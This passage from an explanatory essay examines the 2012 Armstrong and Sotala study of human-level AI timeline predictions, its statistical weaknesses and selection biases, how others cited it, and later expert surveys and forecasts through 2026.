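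Nor did the original study have enough predictions to show that experts and non-experts were alike. The shares of supposed experts and non-experts with horizons of 16 to 25 years, 33.9 and 39.4 percent, differ by only 5.5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

√(0.339 × 0.661 / 62 + 0.394 × 0.606 / 33) ≈ 0.104,

or about 10 points. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 20 points either way. So the data fit a world in which non-experts choose this range 26 points more often than experts, and also one in which they choose it 15 points less often. The calculation assumes independent predictions, and since some people appear more than once, the real margin is probably wider. A gap of 5.5 points would exceed its own margin only in a dataset of around 1,300 predictions.

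A commenter on the August post was more than 95 percent confident that a formal test would find no difference between the groups. Armstrong agreed, and said he had not run one because, with so little data and so many possible biases, it would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty". His caution was sensible, but it applies equally to the paper's claim that the groups were indistinguishable, because a small sample can fail to show a real difference.

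Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret, because non-experts might resemble experts simply from listening to them. A reader suggested this in the discussion of *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, the Less Wrong post that announced the paper in November 2012, and another participant remembered seeing many non-experts base their predictions on what experts had said. In August, someone had objected that people who copied the experts would share their calendar dates, not their horizons. But most of the predictions were made so close together that shared dates would also produce similar horizons.

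A real difference would be just as ambiguous. AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts points out that the second explanation doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. If everyone makes an honest but imprecise estimate and only the most optimistic enter the field, the field will be too optimistic. There is also some evidence that expertise makes little difference. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey, people in computer science and in other parts of academia seemed to hold similar views, though AI Impacts had not examined that result in detail.

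### Comparing failed predictions with the rest

By 2012, the dates given in 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most of these predictions came from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, a period of reduced funding and interest. Armstrong and Sotala saw an "uncanny similarity" between the time horizons of these failed predictions and those of the other groups they had charted, and concluded that recent predictions could well suffer from the same biases. In August, Armstrong had made the stronger claim that well-informed, unbiased experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to repeat the pattern of their mistaken predecessors.

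The trouble is that a prediction's horizon affects whether it has had time to fail. This is a selection bias, which arises when the very feature under study makes some cases more likely to enter the sample. AI Impacts explained the problem with an imaginary set of forecasters whose habits never change. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one forecaster predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. At the end of 2010, with no AI, the record looks like this:

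| Year of prediction | Horizons that have failed | Horizons still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10, 20 and 30 years | None |
| 1990 | 10 and 20 years | 30 years |
| 2000 | 10 years | 20 and 30 years |

The failures are three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction, although forecasters chose each horizon equally often. Their average horizon is about 17 years, compared with 20 for the full set and 27 for the predictions still open. Failed predictions can therefore have shorter horizons than the rest even when forecasters' habits don't change.

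If the failures match the full set instead, forecasters' habits must have changed. The forecasters of 2010 could give all the predictions the same 3:2:1 mix as the failures by adding six ten-year predictions, three twenty-year predictions and no thirty-year predictions, but they would then be behaving quite differently from their predecessors. So the similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found, taken at face value, is evidence against their conclusion that recent predictors were repeating an old pattern.

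The bias matters because the typical horizon and the typical time between predictions are both around twenty years. A thirty-year prediction made after 1982, for example, could not have failed by 2012. If the predictions had been made a century apart, the bias would hardly matter, because nearly all the old ones would have had time to fail.

Armstrong had considered part of this problem. He noticed that the failures included no very long horizons and attributed this to the lack of such predictions before the 1990s. That explains the absence of the longest horizons, but only because he reduced the Michie poll to a single date. It does not address horizons of twenty to fifty years, where many predictions were still open. With only 15 failures, the share in any one range could easily be off by more than twenty percentage points, so a similarity judged by eye is weak evidence either way.

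A better test groups predictions by when people made them, regardless of whether they have failed. AI Impacts did this with the cleaned data, comparing predictions from before 2000 with later ones. For each time horizon, it calculated the share of predictions in each group that placed AI within that time. The two shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce.

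This supports Armstrong and Sotala's impression that people's horizons had changed little, but the samples are again small, since AI Impacts lists 18 earlier predictions and 41 later ones by group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way of comparing two distributions. With samples of this size, a difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the cumulative distributions are at least about 38 percentage points apart somewhere, so the test could miss a substantial change in people's horizons.

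The six predictions from before 1980 are still an exception, with unusually short horizons, but the sample is small and the much larger Michie poll found longer horizons. Similar horizons in the later decades would be some evidence that predictors were not learning from events. AI Impacts considered this evidence weak, because horizons would also stay the same if AI had a constant chance of arriving each year.

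### Why accuracy remains unmeasured

Measuring accuracy requires comparing predicted dates with the actual date, and there is still no agreement that human-level AI has arrived. All 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 were bound to be wrong, because human-level AI did not exist yet. If it arrives in 2040, every prediction that has come due by the end of 2039 will have failed, including any that missed by only a year.

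Scoring the predictions early would also favour late dates. By 2012, Good's guess of 1978 was off by at least 34 years, while a guess of 2200 could not yet be shown to be wrong, however poor the reasons for it.

Comparing horizons does not solve this problem. If an expert in 1970 and a journalist in 2010 both say "twenty years", they have predicted 1990 and 2030, and one date may be far closer than the other. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged in their paper that experts could still be more accurate than non-experts. Three months later, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* nevertheless described their result as showing little difference in "predictive accuracy", which Armstrong and Sotala had not measured.

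Commenters on the August post suggested checking who had accurately predicted milestones that AI had already reached, such as winning at chess, and whether those people gave different dates for human-level AI. Such predictions can be scored because the outcomes are known. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. However, one commenter doubted that any milestone except chess had a long record of predictions. Someone who predicted chess well would also not necessarily predict human-level AI well.

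## How the study was used and how later forecasters worked

Readers drew different conclusions from the study's finding that timeline predictions were unreliable. Some concluded that human-level AI could come at almost any time, others that nobody needed to worry about it yet. Later forecasters asked selected groups of people more precise questions, and some made short-term predictions that could soon be checked.

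### Wider uncertainty or less worry

At the 2012 Summit, Armstrong advised people to widen their uncertainty in both directions. His own 80 percent range was 5 to 100 years. He argued that anyone who insists on 2040 needs extraordinary evidence, because they are claiming that every expert with a different date is wrong. Spreading the probability over many years contradicts fewer experts. He didn't think this uncertainty made the subject less pressing. He said many AI designs might behave dangerously in unexpected ways, so programmers should be able to convince moderate sceptics that a design is safe, advice that applies whenever AI is developed.

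In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose own predictions are in the dataset, cited the study as evidence that "no one knows, they just guess". In the same essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which the site Robohub carried, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years and told readers to relax.

Ignorance about when human-level AI will arrive doesn't support that advice, because it includes not knowing whether arrival is centuries away. Brooks had separate reasons for expecting a long wait. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, could not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. After a century of flight, engineers had only recently made a winged machine land on a branch, and they had needed new mathematics more than faster computers. These examples suggest that AI still needed new insights, but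 they don't show how long those insights would take to find, so his estimate of centuries was another expert guess.

Brooks also wrote that most of the predictions had been outright wrong, but only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed by 2012. He repeated the finding that experts and non-experts gave the same dates. Grace reported the spreadsheet error eighteen months later.

Several people discussing the essay in the Less Wrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* agreed with Brooks that human-level AI was probably far off. One of them still rejected the call to relax, because safety work is more likely to succeed if it starts early.

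Mark Piesing wrote about the research for *Wired UK* in 2013 and included a response from Robin Hanson. When one of the researchers linked to the article in the Less Wrong post *Journalist's piece about predicting AI*, a reader objected that the original analysis contained no breakdown favouring philosophers. The researcher's reply was about arguments rather than professions. Some philosophical arguments about AI were pretty good, the researcher said, whereas timeline predictions seemed uniformly ungrounded.

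### What other researchers took from the study

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they cited the 2014 article as a warning that predictions about AI are often inaccurate. They added that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when one asks. That claim is too strong for the data, since most of the 95 predictions came from a single twenty-year period.

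In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called twenty years the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. In the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, one participant compared AI predictors with economists at banks, who also want to make an impression and hold a defensible position. Those economists seldom forecast more than five years ahead. If the two groups have similar incentives, those incentives alone can't explain why AI predictors choose twenty years.

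In 2016, Muehlhauser used the study's table of the tasks that experts do well and badly in Open Philanthropy's investigation of AI risk. The spreadsheet error doesn't affect that table, and Muehlhauser listed Grace's correction among the sources. He concluded that people knew very little about AI timelines and gave a 70 percent range of roughly 10 to 120 years. The surveys still seemed to carry some information, because experts could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away but had not.

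Muehlhauser also offered a less cynical explanation for the cluster. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years ahead because anything sooner seems impossible without a clear path, and anything later seems overconfident. Such predictions could be sincere and still provide little information about AI.

A decade after the correction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND cited the 2014 article in their *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) to support the statement that forecasting methods have limited track records. That statement is true whatever the mislabelled column contained, but readers who follow the reference will find the faulty comparison in the article.

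### Asking a defined group for probabilities

Most of the 95 predictions came from people who had volunteered them, and each person defined the predicted event differently. Armstrong also had to convert each prediction to a single year. Müller and Bostrom avoided much of this difficulty by inviting four groups to answer the same questions. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked for the years by which its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

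| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

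Giving three dates also makes it easier to judge whether a forecast has failed. The overall 10 percent year, 2022, passed without such a machine. That would have proved a single prediction of "2022" wrong, but a forecast that gives a 10 percent chance by that year should turn out this way nine times in ten.

The much-quoted overall median of 2040 was heavily influenced by people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 42 percent of the replies. Their median was 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Most of those invited didn't answer. Selection therefore remained a problem, although readers could see its extent. The published figures also exclude anyone who answered "never", which 28 people did for the 90 percent question, so the true 90 percent median is somewhat later than 2075.

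AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys. One, conducted in 2023 and published in January 2024, asked 2,778 published AI researchers about tasks and occupations separately. Sarma and colleagues give a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain the 69-year gap. Different wordings of questions about the same event also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

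Differences of that size show how much the mixed definitions in the 2012 dataset could have widened the spread of its dates. They also let anyone quoting a survey choose which date to report. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on the AI Impacts site, the earlier, task-based date has received far wider coverage.

Hanson changed the question more radically, asking researchers how far their own part of AI had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Most answered 10 percent or less. At that pace, the whole distance would take at least 200 years, far longer than researchers estimate when asked for a date. Experts can answer Hanson's question from what they have seen, but the extrapolation assumes a steady pace, and that assumption has since failed badly in at least one area, mathematics.

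Surveys seem to reduce the bias towards early dates among people who volunteer predictions, but AI Impacts' estimate of about a decade is based on limited evidence. The largest gap between survey answers and public statements, 23 years, came from a survey of people outside AI, for whom there were very few comparable statements. The 11-year gap for AI researchers came from Kruel's interviews, which were also included in the public statements.

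The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel of experts new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts, and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts. The 2012 dataset could show only the disagreement, because the dates Armstrong and Sotala assigned to predictions don't show how unsure each forecaster was.

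### Scoring predictions that come due sooner

None of these surveys shows who is right about human-level AI. For now, forecasters can only be checked on their predictions of nearer events, and someone at the Summit asked Armstrong whether he had tried this. He replied that a person who makes better interim predictions is more likely to make a good prediction of human-level AI, but that this was "still not very solid".

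Armstrong tried to test a forecaster's record by having volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The volunteers gave much lower marks than Kurzweil gave himself. Predictions that can be graded so differently are not much use for testing a forecaster.

More recent forecasters have mostly predicted scores on published tests, which leave less room for argument. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group reported on 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of 2025:

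| Test | Best score at the outset | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

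This is a good record for a year of rapid change, and the errors included both overestimates and underestimates. The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This result bears most on Armstrong's question. People who agree about test scores can still disagree about how much those scores indicate about human-level AI. A single year of benchmark results could not settle which group had the better timeline.

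The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert forecast that the top score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that actual performance soon exceeded most of the near-term forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of those problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong had used as an example of something whose date nobody could predict, and it was proved a year later.

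The early success and the programming scores together suggest that recent experts, unlike the optimists of the 1960s, have underestimated how fast AI would progress. A single early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast for 2040, though.

### Whether the dates stayed near 2040

When Armstrong and Sotala's paper came out in November 2012, a commenter on Less Wrong suspected that experts were converging on a date around 2040, and that predictions clustered about 20 years ahead only because many experts had made theirs recently. Armstrong saw no sign of a consensus, since predictors rarely cited one another. The commenter replied that election forecasters constantly read each other's work without citing it in their predictions, and suggested waiting to see whether forecasts still clustered around 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s.

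By 2016, Muehlhauser had the impression from a chart of past forecasts that the median forecast date had moved about a year later every year. The surveys since then give better evidence of the trend. The table includes two earlier conference polls that Müller and Bostrom describe, and the panel results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

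| Year asked | Respondents | Event | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 conference participants | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 conference participants | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, all groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | The same | 2050 | 37 |
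| 2022 | AI Impacts | Every task, better than humans | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Non-physical work, better than leading professionals | 2050 | 24 |

The most-cited authors of 2013 and the expert panel of 2026 both said 2050, which looks like a fixed date drawing closer. But the panel's figure assumes that its event happens before 2100, and the median expert thought this only 80 percent likely. For an overall probability of one half, the conditional probability must reach

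0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent.

The panel's conditional median was 2050 and its 75 percent year was 2065, which puts the 62.5 percent year around 2057. That is 31 years ahead, the same distance as in 2009. The calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, but it still undermines the neat conclusion.

The panel also forecast a much harder milestone. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most panellists must then agree that it exists. The 2013 experts' definition required only a machine as good as a typical human in most professions, so an unchanged date could mean that people had become more optimistic.

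AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys come closest to a repeated measurement, and the median predicted date moved 13 years earlier between them. It would have stayed the same if forecasters had held to a fixed date, and moved one year later if they had kept placing AI a fixed number of years away.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its dates even faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in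 the world. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone closer to human-level AI, before 2028.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. Unlike earlier predictors, they got quick feedback, and they revised their dates in response. But they were unsure why their model had failed, and they used a filtered version of it, along with several simpler extrapolations, to reach the new dates. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace remained plausible.

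The two groups of 2026 disagree by more than their definitions can easily explain. The panel's figures imply about a one-in-five chance of its event by 2039, with the same allowance for the 20 percent who may never see it. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. Sarma and colleagues found that such disagreements persist even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

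In 2012, the stereotypical prediction that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away meant it would arrive between 2027 and 2037. Lifland and colleagues' dates fall at the very start of that period, and the panel's median falls 13 years after its end. If human-level AI arrives in that period, the people who made the stereotypical prediction will have been roughly right, even if they were guessing.
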